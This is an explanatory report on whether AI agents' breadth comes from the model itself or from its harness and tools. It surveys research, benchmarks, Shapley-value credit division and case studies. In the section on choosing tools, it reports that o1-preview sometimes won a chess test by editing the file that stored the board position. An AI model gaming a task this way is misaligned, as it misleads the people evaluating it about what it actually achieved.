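The client and server first agree on a version of the protocol and the features they will use. The client then requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the fields it needs. When the model outputs a tool call, the client sends it to the server, which usually translates it into an API request and returns the result. Servers can also provide documents and ready-made prompts. Because most servers rely on existing APIs, the protocol mainly gives models access to older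 software.

Anthropic's competitors adopted the protocol quickly. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft followed within months. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, and counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the development kits. Automated systems download the same kits repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. By 2026 harnesses normally included the protocol. Zhu and colleagues, for example, made it one of four standard ways to extend their personal agent.

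### Services and compound systems

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an early form of the services view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones. If they could eventually cover every task people wanted done, the collection would have general abilities even if no single system in it did. He called this "comprehensive AI services". Much writing on AI risk had instead assumed that advanced AI would be a single general agent with its own goals.

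Drexler's account fits well with agents that pass work to search engines, solvers and other models, but less well with language models themselves. Although it allows for broad components, it gives less reason to expect one training process to produce so many skills at once.

Matei Zaharia and colleagues argued in *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* (2024) that improving a compound AI system is sometimes cheaper than improving the model inside it. They defined such a system as one that handles a task with several interacting parts, such as repeated model calls, a search component and outside tools. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. Having the original model write many solutions and testing each one might raise it to 80%.

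The gain from extra attempts depends on how the model fails. If every attempt at every problem has a 30% chance of success, a model with five independent attempts and a perfect test would solve about 83% of problems (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). If the model always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing. The method also needs a reliable test, which is available in a coding contest but usually not for business advice.

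Zaharia and colleagues had other reasons for building compound systems. A trained model's knowledge is fixed, but a database can supply it with new information every day. Software around the model can also control who may see a file, which is more dependable than training the model to do so.

Someone also has to build the system for each kind of work. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how much specialist effort this takes. In one of its examples, engineers wrote custom code checks, made logs available to the agent, and organised the documentation for it to use. An agent's breadth therefore comes partly from these specialists' work, just as the personal computer's breadth came from the work of software firms.

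Seong and colleagues propose automating this work. One agent would attempt the task, another would diagnose the failures, and a third would rewrite the harness. They report no experiments, so their paper is better evidence of how much work harnesses now require than of how easily agents could take over that work.

### The binding constraint thesis

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit argument for the harness's importance. Its "Binding Constraint Thesis" is that, on long tasks that need many steps, tools and recovery from errors, the harness often affects performance more than the choice between leading models of similar ability does.

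Every agent's score comes from a model and a harness together, although benchmark results often name only the model. The argument starts from this premise, which is hard to dispute.

Zhang and colleagues then use control theory to explain why the harness should matter so much. At each step, the agent's state contains its full context and saved memory, but the model receives only a version of it that the harness selects. The harness also updates the state after each action.

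They attribute three aspects of reliability to this loop. A run is stable if its expected distance from the goal does not increase. Context drift measures how far the model's input has moved from the original task. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and the model receiving a correction. If the harness detects a failed software test at step 10 but does not report it to the model until step 14, the model may spend the steps in between building on broken code.

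Zhang and colleagues accept that a better model causes fewer faults, but they say the response to a fault depends on the harness. That division is too sharp for many current agents, because a model that can run commands through its harness can also save notes, reread the task and test its own work. The control-theory argument shows that a harness can limit a good model, but not that reliability depends on the harness alone.

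The next premise is empirical and concerns two kinds of variance in scores. Harness variance is how much a model's score varies across harnesses, the software and services around the model. Model variance is how much scores vary across models in the same harness. Suppose model A scores 50 in one harness and 60 in another, while model B scores 52 and 62. Each model's two scores are 5 points from their average, so the harness variance is 5² = 25. The two scores in each harness are 1 point from their average, so the model variance is 1² = 1.

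The thesis predicts that harness variance will often be at least as large as model variance, and Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of nearly eight to one in their own experiment. They say a controlled experiment on long tasks would count against the thesis if it showed more model variance than harness variance among comparable models.

The result depends largely on the restriction to comparable models. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, and harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate. When models are similar, the variance due to the model will usually be small. They also admit that they have no clean test of comparability, since the leaderboard scores themselves depend on harnesses. The thesis is useful to a company choosing among the best models of 2026, but it does not predict what would happen if the company replaced one of them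 with a model from 2022.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaderboards should disclose the harness, and that researchers should compare models either in one fixed harness or across several deliberately varied ones. These recommendations require weaker premises than the thesis does. Even if the harness mattered half as much as the model, a leaderboard that omitted it could still rank models in the wrong order.

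The thesis supports the wider services view less directly. It concerns differences between scores, and differences between models could account for little of that variation even if every model contributes a great deal. Most of its evidence also comes from coding tasks, which measure how well an agent does one broad kind of work more than how many kinds it can do.

### Choosing and combining tools

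The services view does not easily explain why agents became so broad only recently, even though many of their tools are old. By 2019, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had more than 100,000 add-on "skills" for things like quizzes, food orders and household lights, but it had little ability to choose among them. Users often had to name the skill they wanted, and Alexa could rarely combine several to handle a request that no developer had anticipated.

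Language models are much better at choosing and combining tools, which suggests that this is itself a general skill. A hundred tools can form 9,900 ordered pairs and 970,200 sequences of three different tools. Most of these sequences are useless, but developers still cannot write a program in advance for every useful one. A model can put together a suitable sequence from the request and the tool descriptions. The tools determine which actions are possible, but a person or a program still has to find the right combination.

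Defenders of the services view can reply that this skill is less reliable than it looks. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* argues that a harness moves errors from the task to the choice of tool. For example, a system that could count letters correctly with code may fail to notice that it should use code. The essay predicts that such failures will be rarer but harder to predict and diagnose. It offers no measurements, but the compound-interest example shows how a user could get the wrong amount even though the calculator works correctly.

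Occasional mistakes in choosing or setting up tools can add up over a long task. If a model selects and sets up the right tool 95% of the time, even perfect tools can give the right result at only 95% of steps. If the errors are independent and can't be corrected, a ten-step task would succeed about 60% of the time.

The essay attributes this judgement to the harness, which is accurate when a separate program decides where to send each request. But in many agents, the model makes that choice. The reply then partly supports the other side, because the model's judgement determines how much users benefit from the tools. In 2025 Palisade Research gave several models access to a command line and asked them to win at chess against a strong engine. The command line worked as designed, but OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes used it to cheat by editing the file that stored the position.

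Harness designers can make the choice easier by offering fewer tools. Zhang and colleagues cite the web company Vercel, which reduced one agent's tools from 15 to 2 by removing most of the specialised tools its engineers had built. The agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%, though Vercel tested only five questions. The simpler agent could run ordinary commands, and the model decided which ones to run. It searched files with Unix programs such as grep, which dates from the 1970s.

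## The case that the model itself is general

People who credit the model for AI's generality point out that the tools are older than the model. Unix users had been searching files with grep for about fifty years before a language model ran it. Search engines date from the 1990s, and companies have published web APIs since about 2000. In all that time nobody wrote a program that could take an arbitrary request in ordinary words and use such tools to meet it. The range of things a computer could do on request then grew within a few years, while the tools stayed much the same and the language model was new.

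### The tools came first

Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld, at the University of Washington, tried to build such a program in the early 1990s. Their "softbot" ran Unix commands and internet services such as file transfer and email for its user. The user stated a goal, and a planning program searched for a sequence of commands that would reach it. The planner could find sequences that nobody had scripted, so combining tools automatically is not new. But the researchers had to describe every command in formal logic, listing what must be true before it runs and what it changes, and the softbot could not use a command without a description. The user's goal also had to fit the same logic.

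A language model can work from the manuals programmers wrote for each other, and its training text usually includes many examples of any common command being used. Users can also state their goal in their own words. Adding more tools had not solved this problem, as Alexa's 100,000 add-ons showed.

The tools changed too, as defenders of the services view can point out, because developers wrote special descriptions and a shared protocol for models. But most of that work came after models were able to use it. The language models of 2015 could not have chosen an agent's next command, although a programmer at the time could have written a simple agent's control loop.

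This history shows which part was missing, but not how much that part contributes. A car may need only a battery to start, but the engine provides most of the power to drive it.

### Learning a task from the prompt

The ability that earlier programs lacked became widely known with GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They trained a network with 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict the next token of text, mostly from the web. They then tested it on dozens of tasks without adjusting any of those numbers. The input for each test contained an instruction and either no worked examples, one, or as many as would fit, typically between 10 and 100.

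Suppose the input is "Lisbon → L6, Rome → R4, Cairo →". A model that continues with "C5" has picked up an unstated rule, which is to write the first letter followed by the number of letters. The model computes p(answer | examples, question; θ), where θ stands for all the numbers set in training. This in-context learning does not change θ, whereas ordinary training for a new task does. Everything the model receives about the task is in the examples and the question.

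With examples in the input, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions and about 10% of five-digit ones. To check whether it had memorized the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. But GPT-3 did no better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Any current model does far better on all these tasks, but in 2020 it was surprising that one network could attempt so many tasks that its developers had not prepared it for.

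Installing a program is different because somebody has already written out the whole procedure, and the computer follows it exactly. Three city names fit many possible rules, and the model has to settle on one. The program also stays installed, while the examples affect the model only as long as they are in its input. Karpathy's comparison of a prompt to a program fits what the user does, but it fits what the user has to supply much less well.

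Researchers know part of how a language model uses earlier text. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", small parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If "R4" followed "Rome" earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of "R4" the next time "Rome" appears. Looser versions match similar words instead of identical ones, which is closer to following a pattern. Induction heads form during a short stretch of training, when the model also becomes much better at using earlier text. The evidence that they cause this improvement is strong for small models but mostly indirect for large ones.

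It is less clear how much a model learns from the examples and how much they only point it to a skill it already has. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) gave models examples with randomly chosen answers, such as a glowing film review marked "negative", and accuracy barely fell. The examples seemed mainly to convey the subject and the format. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) then swapped the labels consistently, so that every good review was marked "negative". Unlike the small models, the largest ones answered with the swapped labels. They were therefore using a rule that contradicted their training, which is hard to explain if the examples only pointed them to an existing skill.

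### Task by task or by generalising

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo contrasted two ways of getting a machine to do many things. In the task-based approach, people optimise a system separately for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, which he illustrated with GPT-2 and GPT-3, a system draws on its experience of other tasks to do new ones with little or no training on them.

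Electricity is Ngo's main example of the task-based approach. It is powerful and has many uses, but people have to design a device for each one, such as a lamp, motor or heater. He also includes computers, because people must write detailed instructions for each piece of software, and the game-playing systems of the time, which each mastered StarCraft, Dota or Go by practising that game an enormous number of times. His best example of generalisation is people. Some can run a company by reusing skills they acquired for other purposes, even though neither evolution nor childhood trained them to do it.

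Ngo thought the difference would matter for a job like running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the firm's culture, its rivals and the government. Nobody can simulate all this well enough for a system to practise millions of times, and there are too few real chief executives to learn from. He therefore expected that a machine would have to learn skills on tasks with more data and apply them to running a company.

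Ngo's claim is stronger than the one made by the ladder of generality. On the ladder, each task can take less and less effort, but people still prepare the machine for each one. Ngo claims that training on other tasks can provide that preparation. He concedes that the two approaches form a spectrum, because people can divide up tasks as they like. For example, AlphaZero trained by playing itself and then faced human opponents with different styles, which could count as one task or two. A general model is easy to recognise only when the new task is plainly unlike anything in its training.

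Ngo also thought the task-based approach would achieve a lot wherever data was plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and thought it might automate most of medicine, law and mathematics. Language models now do a great deal of mathematics, but their developers also trained them heavily on it, so this success can't be clearly attributed to either of the approaches he contrasted.

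### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives a reason to expect the balance between tools and model to keep shifting towards the model. Sutton describes several fields in which researchers built their own understanding into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and as computing became cheaper, methods based on search and learning did better. Chess researchers programmed in what strong players know, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching through huge numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Go and computer vision followed a similar course.

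Many harnesses contain the same kind of knowledge. Their designers fix the order of steps, write a special tool for each operation, and add rules about which tool to use for which question. If Sutton's pattern holds, better-trained models will make much of this unnecessary. Already, models trained to reason at length no longer need ReAct's prompts, and Vercel's agent improved after engineers removed most of its specialised tools.

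The lesson does not apply to everything around the model. A model cannot learn from its training that a train was cancelled this morning, and a bank would not replace its ledger with balances stored in a model. Permission rules exist to limit what an agent can do, so a more capable agent may need more of them.

Sutton's essay is also about methods, and a general method can produce a narrow machine, such as Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Stockfish combines search with a small trained network, so it is a good example of the bitter lesson, yet any language model would still benefit from calling it as a tool. The lesson is a good reason to expect workarounds for weak models to disappear, but it gives little reason to expect models to replace tools.

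### A language model in control of a humanoid robot

Most tests of agents use software, where models have the most training text and the tools already accept written commands. Both advantages are weaker when a model controls a robot. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model ran in a coding harness, so it acted by writing and running code.

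In three of the ten tasks, the model had to work out an answer and then carry it out by hand: playing a given melody on a toy piano, playing a checkmate in one move, and adding a number on an abacus. The others were to put a box on a shelf, load a dish into a dishwasher, load a washing machine, fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor, pour water through a coffee dripper, water some plants, and walk to a goal. For each task, a model had five practice episodes in different scenes and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted ten new scenes, each with a different room, layout and task details, starting each time from a copy of those files.

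GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol 41. With partial credit, their scores out of 100 were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. Astra was perfect on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model the firm tested reached the goal in every walking episode. The models did badly on the household tasks. Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts, and no robot finished with any laundry in the machine.

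The best evidence here for a general model is how little practice the models had. A person usually teaches a robot a skill by steering it through the task hundreds of times and then training a network on the recordings, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. These models each had five attempts, and each kept what it learned in its own files.

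The interface makes the walking results harder to interpret. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier models on several robots and found that the score depended as much on the robot's body and the means of control as on the model. When the models moved the joints directly, they mostly failed. None got the same humanoid up from the floor, and the best completed 5.5% of tasks with a robot arm. Speed was one obstacle, because legged robots need about 83 commands a second to move in real time and the models could produce one every few seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while they waited for each command.

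The models did better when they wrote a control program in advance, or when they steered a pretrained policy, a separate network that turns a command such as "forward" into coordinated joint movements. In July 2026 Berman and colleagues concluded that no leading model could control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. The flawless walking in November is therefore strong evidence about the model only if the model's own code kept the robot balanced. The abacus and piano results depend less on whether a pretrained policy was used, because a policy for walking cannot add numbers or read a melody.

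Berman and colleagues also had language models supervise a policy trained for the robot arm. The combination usually did worse than the policy alone, because the supervisor sometimes overrode good movements. But the strongest models helped on tasks that the policy could not do alone. This is roughly what one would expect if the language model has broad abilities and the policy is skilled at controlling the arm.

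Language models have done better in more recent results. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks them first and second in its Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from robot-control benchmarks. Both rank ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground also tracks the share of tasks in which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. Within three months, this share grew from 25% to 43% on the five benchmarks that Playground has followed longest. The robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, also warns that controlling a robot with a language model may be less reliable than using established control systems, which matters a great deal where safety is at stake.

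A general model overtaking specialised ones is the pattern Sutton described. The result would be less impressive if the AI companies had trained these models on large amounts of simulated robotics, and outsiders usually can't check whether they did. Gaynor points out in *Generality* that almost no developer publishes enough about its training data to show whether a test has leaked into it.

### Breadth bought one domain at a time

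Some critics think models are broad because their training data covers many subjects. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, grants in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that language models are more general than the single-purpose algorithms before them. He attributes this to the public web, which covers a huge range of subjects. Once developers had used nearly all of it, he writes, progress became "piecemeal". To improve a model in one programming language or one area of finance, researchers find or generate data on that subject, remove poor and duplicate text, and rephrase what remains.

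Developers build practice environments to teach a model to act. For example, a model might practice ordering the cheapest red kettle from a copy of an online shop. It tries the task many times, a program checks the final order, and training makes the choices that led to correct orders more likely. Someone has to build the shop, write the tasks and make sure the checker accepts only correct orders. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

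On this view, the AI industry resembles the software industry of the 1980s. Lotus studied accounting and sold a spreadsheet, and AI companies now study accounting and put what they learn into the model. Users see one product that does everything, but its makers prepared it for one field after another. The uneven performance of models fits this view. Gaynor asked a model to write a music player in a single web page, and the player worked perfectly. A few days later, the same model failed badly at changing a library in the programming language Rust. A person who could write the music player that well would probably have done better with the library.

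The main reply is that training a model in one field can improve it in others. This never happened with packaged software, where a better payroll program did nothing to improve a word processor. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested for this kind of transfer in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They trained a model to follow instructions on more than 60 sets of language tasks, leaving out all tasks of the type they planned to test. The model still beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 test sets when neither was given examples. The same training worsened small models' results on the omitted types, so the transfer seems to require a large enough model.

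Later evidence is mixed. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics improved little elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Rewarding it for correct answers also improved its other skills, while training it to imitate written solutions often damaged them. AI companies now rely heavily on the first method, which gives the reply some support.

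Berman and colleagues got similarly mixed results with a game they had invented, which no model could have practised beforehand. The player uses pinball flippers to keep a ball in the air. Every model played badly when it moved the flippers directly, but when GPT-5.4 was given the means to train a small network to play, it consistently produced one that played competently.

Ng's account and the reply are compatible, and the evidence supports much of both. Models improve on types of task they have never practised, so skills transfer to some extent, but AI companies would not pay for so many environments if skills transferred freely. Ng's comparison with people is harder to answer, because a person learns to use a new website with far less reading and practice than any model. His complaint that models could not use simple websites reliably is out of date, but a model that catches up after training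 on copies of websites still does not learn as efficiently as a person.

### Models as a record of human culture

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi object to the idea of a general model for another reason. With the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, they argued in *Science* that people should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) groups these models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use knowledge that others have gathered. A market price condenses thousands of facts about supply and demand into one number that a buyer can act on, and a language model does something similar with text. In their example, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants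 and millions of other letter writers.

If they are right, the model is broad because the written record is broad. Shalizi (2025) makes the argument in statistical terms in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*. Training fits a probability model to a vast body of text, and a prompt selects the part of the distribution to sample from. Many prompts appear nowhere in the training text, so the model has to treat different contexts as similar, which statisticians call smoothing. As a much simplified example, suppose a new complaint about a kettle resembles two old ones, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 by similarity. If "refund" came next with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second, its estimated probability in the new complaint is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. In a real model, training determines what counts as similar.

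Smoothing also discards detail. In *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi argue that any statistical model gives up some accuracy in rare situations for better results in common ones. In their example, a model can sort thousands of public comments on a proposed regulation into familiar themes, but it may miss the one that raises a problem nobody had thought of, which could be the most valuable. An experienced official can use an odd case to rethink the rule.

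Shalizi and Farrell (2026) have since extended the argument to agents in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They borrow the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to living people, and intellect, the stored knowledge that intelligence leaves behind. A model holds a simplified map of this stored knowledge and can connect distant parts of it. In mathematics, an agent combines known ideas and checks the result with Lean, a language for checking proofs. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, adds that this is neither an emerging mind nor mere repetition of what people have said.

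In 2025, Farrell and colleagues compared language models with library card catalogues. Unlike a catalogue, an agent can test whether an idea works and try another. The text in the library, like the tools, existed before the models. Most of the world's text was in digital form by the early 2000s, and search engines could find it, but no program could turn a tenancy agreement into a checklist. The text was necessary, but people needed something new to put it to use.

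The prediction about rare cases is the easiest part to test. A model of a given size does trade off rare cases against common ones, but a better model can improve on both. Developers also no longer train models only to reproduce text. They reward correct answers too, which favours whatever works, even if few people ever wrote it. The robot results fit both accounts. The models did well on a puzzle that people have written about at length, and failed at handling loose cloth, which is hard to learn from text. But it is difficult to see how the written record alone could put general models ahead of systems designed for robots.

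Mathematics is even harder to reconcile with the prediction that models will struggle with new problems, because a solution to an open problem is new by definition. Shalizi and Farrell cite the mathematician Nestor Guillen's description of the OpenAI agents that overtook human mathematicians on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Guillen calls the agents wrappers around mathematics that people had built up over millennia. This fairly describes where the ideas came from, but human mathematicians build on the same mathematics, and people don't take that as a sign that mathematicians lack general ability. If every new proof counts as a rearrangement of old ones, then the theory no longer predicts that models will struggle with new problems.

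Farrell and Shalizi make a stronger case about where a model's knowledge comes from than about the limits of what the model can do with it. A model can be general in Ngo's sense, able to take on tasks that nobody prepared it for, even if most of the knowledge it uses comes from people who wrote things down for other reasons. Those people built neither the model nor its tools, so dividing the credit between model and harness leaves them out.

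## How to credit a result that a model and its tools produce together

Even if only the model and the harness could deserve credit for a result, there may be no single answer to how much is due to the model. To see why, suppose a company tests an old and a new model on the same tasks, each in a plain harness and in a good one, and records the share of tasks completed.

| | Plain harness | Good harness |
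|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 50% | 80% |

Compared with the old model in the plain harness, the new model alone adds 30 points and the good harness alone adds 10. Together they add 60, which is 20 more than the sum of the separate gains. Those 20 points are the interaction effect, the part of a joint result that appears only when two factors combine and so can't be credited to either one alone. It could arise, for example, if the good harness shows the model the errors in its code and only the new model can fix most of them.

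If the company had upgraded the model first, its scores would have gone from 20 to 50 to 80, and each upgrade would seem to be worth 30 points. If it had upgraded the harness first, its scores would have gone from 20 to 30 to 80, and the harness would seem to be worth 10 points and the model 50. Both sets of figures are correct, because the points each upgrade adds depend on which one comes first.

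### Averaging over the possible orders

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a joint gain. Each part gets the average of what it adds across all possible orders of adding the parts. The model adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley share is 40. The harness adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is 20. With only two parts, each part's share is the gain it produces alone plus half of the interaction.

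For n parts, the share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the gain with only those parts in place. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

Researchers have started using the rule on agents. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to modules for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) applies it to all 32 combinations of five harness components. Some of these components interfere with each other.

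*Compositional RL* (2026) uses Shapley's rule to credit language models that work in teams, and lists the four conditions that only this rule satisfies. The shares must add up to the whole gain, interchangeable parts must get equal shares, and a part that never changes the result must get nothing. The fourth condition is that if two sets of results are added together, each part's share must be the sum of its shares in the two sets.

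These conditions are reasonable, but choosing them is a judgment about fairness. Someone could instead divide the interaction in proportion to the separate gains of 30 and 10, which would give the model 45 points and the harness 15. The four test scores don't determine which division is right.

The size of the interaction also depends on whether we add or multiply the gains. The new model multiplies the old model's 20% score in the plain harness by 2.5, and the good harness multiplies it by 1.5. If the gains multiply, the two upgrades together should give 20% × 2.5 × 1.5 = 75%. The actual score is 80%, which leaves an interaction of only 5 points, compared with 20 points if the gains add.

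The shares also depend on the starting point, even when the finished system is the same. If the company had compared the new model with a much older one that scored zero in both harnesses, the model's share would have been 65 points and the harness's 15. The model would then have received 81% of the credit instead of 67%.

### When neither part works alone

Now suppose that the model and the harness each score zero alone but 80% together. Many agent tasks are like this. Putting an appointment in a calendar, for example, requires a model to interpret the request and a harness to make the entry. Shapley's rule gives each part 40 points, because it splits the score equally between two indispensable parts, however easy one of them was to build.

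The shares also change with the number of parts counted. If each of Gertler and colleagues' eight harness components were indispensable and counted separately, the system would have nine parts, each credited with 8.9 points. The model's share would fall from 40 points to 8.9, and the harness's would rise to 71.1, although the system would be the same. In such a case, the shares depend mostly on how someone chose to divide the system.

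Most real agents fall between these two examples. A model can play reasonable chess without an engine, for instance, but it cannot issue a refund without access to a payment system. A single percentage for everything an agent does would average over tasks that depend on tools in very different ways.

### Which part is necessary, which explains differences, and which changed

People who ask where an agent's ability comes from may want to know which parts the agent needs, why one agent does better than another, or what changed when agents became useful. Each of these questions requires different evidence.

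A researcher can test whether a part of an agent is necessary by removing it and seeing whether the agent still works. More than one part can be necessary, and so can the electricity supply, so showing that the harness is necessary doesn't show that the model matters less.

A part that every company's agent shares explains none of the difference between the agents, even if none of them could work without it. In the invented example, if every company used the new model, the gap between 50% and 80% would come entirely from the harness. If every company used the good harness, the gap between 30% and 80% would come entirely from the model.

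Only something that changed, such as a new model or a better harness, can explain why agents became useful when they did.

Three arguments about agents seem to conflict, but they answer different questions and could all be true of the same agent. The observation that an agent loses abilities when someone disconnects its tools is about what the agent needs. Zhang and colleagues' binding constraint thesis, that the harness often matters more than the choice among similar models, is about why agents differ. The argument that the tools are older than the model is about what has changed over time.

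### Skill that someone has paid for

Whether a system is general is a somewhat different question from these. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued that even excellent performance can leave it open, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data.

If an engineer solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution as a program, the program will get that puzzle right every time. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineer, who could have solved many other puzzles, while the program can solve only this one.

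Training data can have the same effect. In Chollet's example, a simple table stores game situations with a good move for each. Given a new situation, it returns the move for the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at anything else. He also cites OpenAI Five, a system that trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players at the video game Dota 2. When the public could play against it, within days non-champions found ways to beat it reliably.

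Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has seen. Suppose two systems each complete 80% of tax returns correctly, one with ten worked examples and no special software, the other with a million examples and a database of tax rules. They are equally skilled, but the first system's result is much better evidence of generality.

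This argument weakens some of the evidence for both the model and the harness. A chess engine or a hand-written tool for reading invoices is built-in knowledge, and a copy of an online shop where a model practises buying things is a source of training data. A fair test of generality would use tasks that neither the model's trainers nor the harness's designers had prepared for.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want a particular task done. A business that needs its tax returns done has little reason to care how the system learned to do them. Measuring efficiency is also difficult. Chollet proposed ARC, a set of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle more than general intelligence.

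### Whether a tool can be part of the thinker

So far, this report has counted the model and the tool as separate contributors. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) gave a reason to reject that division, at least for people. They argued that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside the head.

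Clark and Chalmers give the example of the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape to find out whether it will fit, not only to put it in position. Clark and Chalmers conclude that some of the credit for working out whether a shape fits belongs outside the head.

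Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, much as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. The entry counts as a belief because he uses the notebook constantly, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains, and perhaps also because he accepted the entry when he wrote it.

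Only some of an agent's tools would meet these conditions. A notes file that the agent wrote earlier and the harness loads at the start of every run is a lot like Otto's notebook. A web search is not, because a careful agent should check the results before relying on them. Clark and Chalmers doubted that the internet would meet their conditions for most people, but they were writing in 1998.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being connected to a thinker does not make something part of the thinker. They mock the opposite view by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. They also point out that nerves connect to muscles and make them contract, but are not part of the muscles. In their view, whether an object is part of a thinker depends on the kind of process that happens inside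 the object.

A defender of Clark and Chalmers can reply that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, though neurons are parts of a thinker. But Adams and Aizawa are right that a reliable connection does not by itself make something part of a thinker. They say thinking must involve states whose meaning, unlike a written word's, does not come from social convention. It is unclear whether a language model passes this test even without tools, so the test doesn't help much in deciding where an agent's thinking ends.

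The extended mind thesis gives a reason to treat some models and their tools as one system when dividing credit, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to spend money on a better model or a better harness. Clark and Chalmers also grant that the abilities a person keeps regardless of which tools are nearby are of interest in their own right. A model's own abilities are too, because developers can move the model from one harness to another.

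### Google's $916.92 operating system

In May 2026 a team of AI agents built a basic operating system that could run a free version of the video game Doom. Google (2026) announced that the agents had worked from a single prompt, with no further human guidance or corrections. They used the company's new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in its agent app, Antigravity 2.0. The project took 93 subagents and 15,314 model calls, and would have cost $916.92 at Google's prices for developers.

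Google's engineers had built a harness for the project that gave agents seven roles, including a coordinator that divided up the work, workers that wrote the code, and an auditor that looked for cheating. After starting a set number of subagents, the coordinator saved its progress to files and handed over to a fresh copy of itself before its context window filled up. A scheduled check found agents that had stalled so that another agent could restart them.

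Google presented the result as evidence of how intelligent its Gemini models had become, and said that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could not achieve it. In the invented example, this corresponds to comparing the old and new models in the good harness. But Google does not report whether the older model had the same harness and as many attempts. It also gives no result for the new model in a plain harness, so we cannot tell how much the seven roles and the other features contributed.

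Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, call Google's "single prompt" claim misleading, because Google says later in the same post that the prompts ran to many thousands of lines. That remark comes in a passage about organising the agents, so it may refer to the harness's standing instructions rather than the request for an operating system. Either way, people put a lot of work into the text that guided the agents, and the $916.92 does not include that work.

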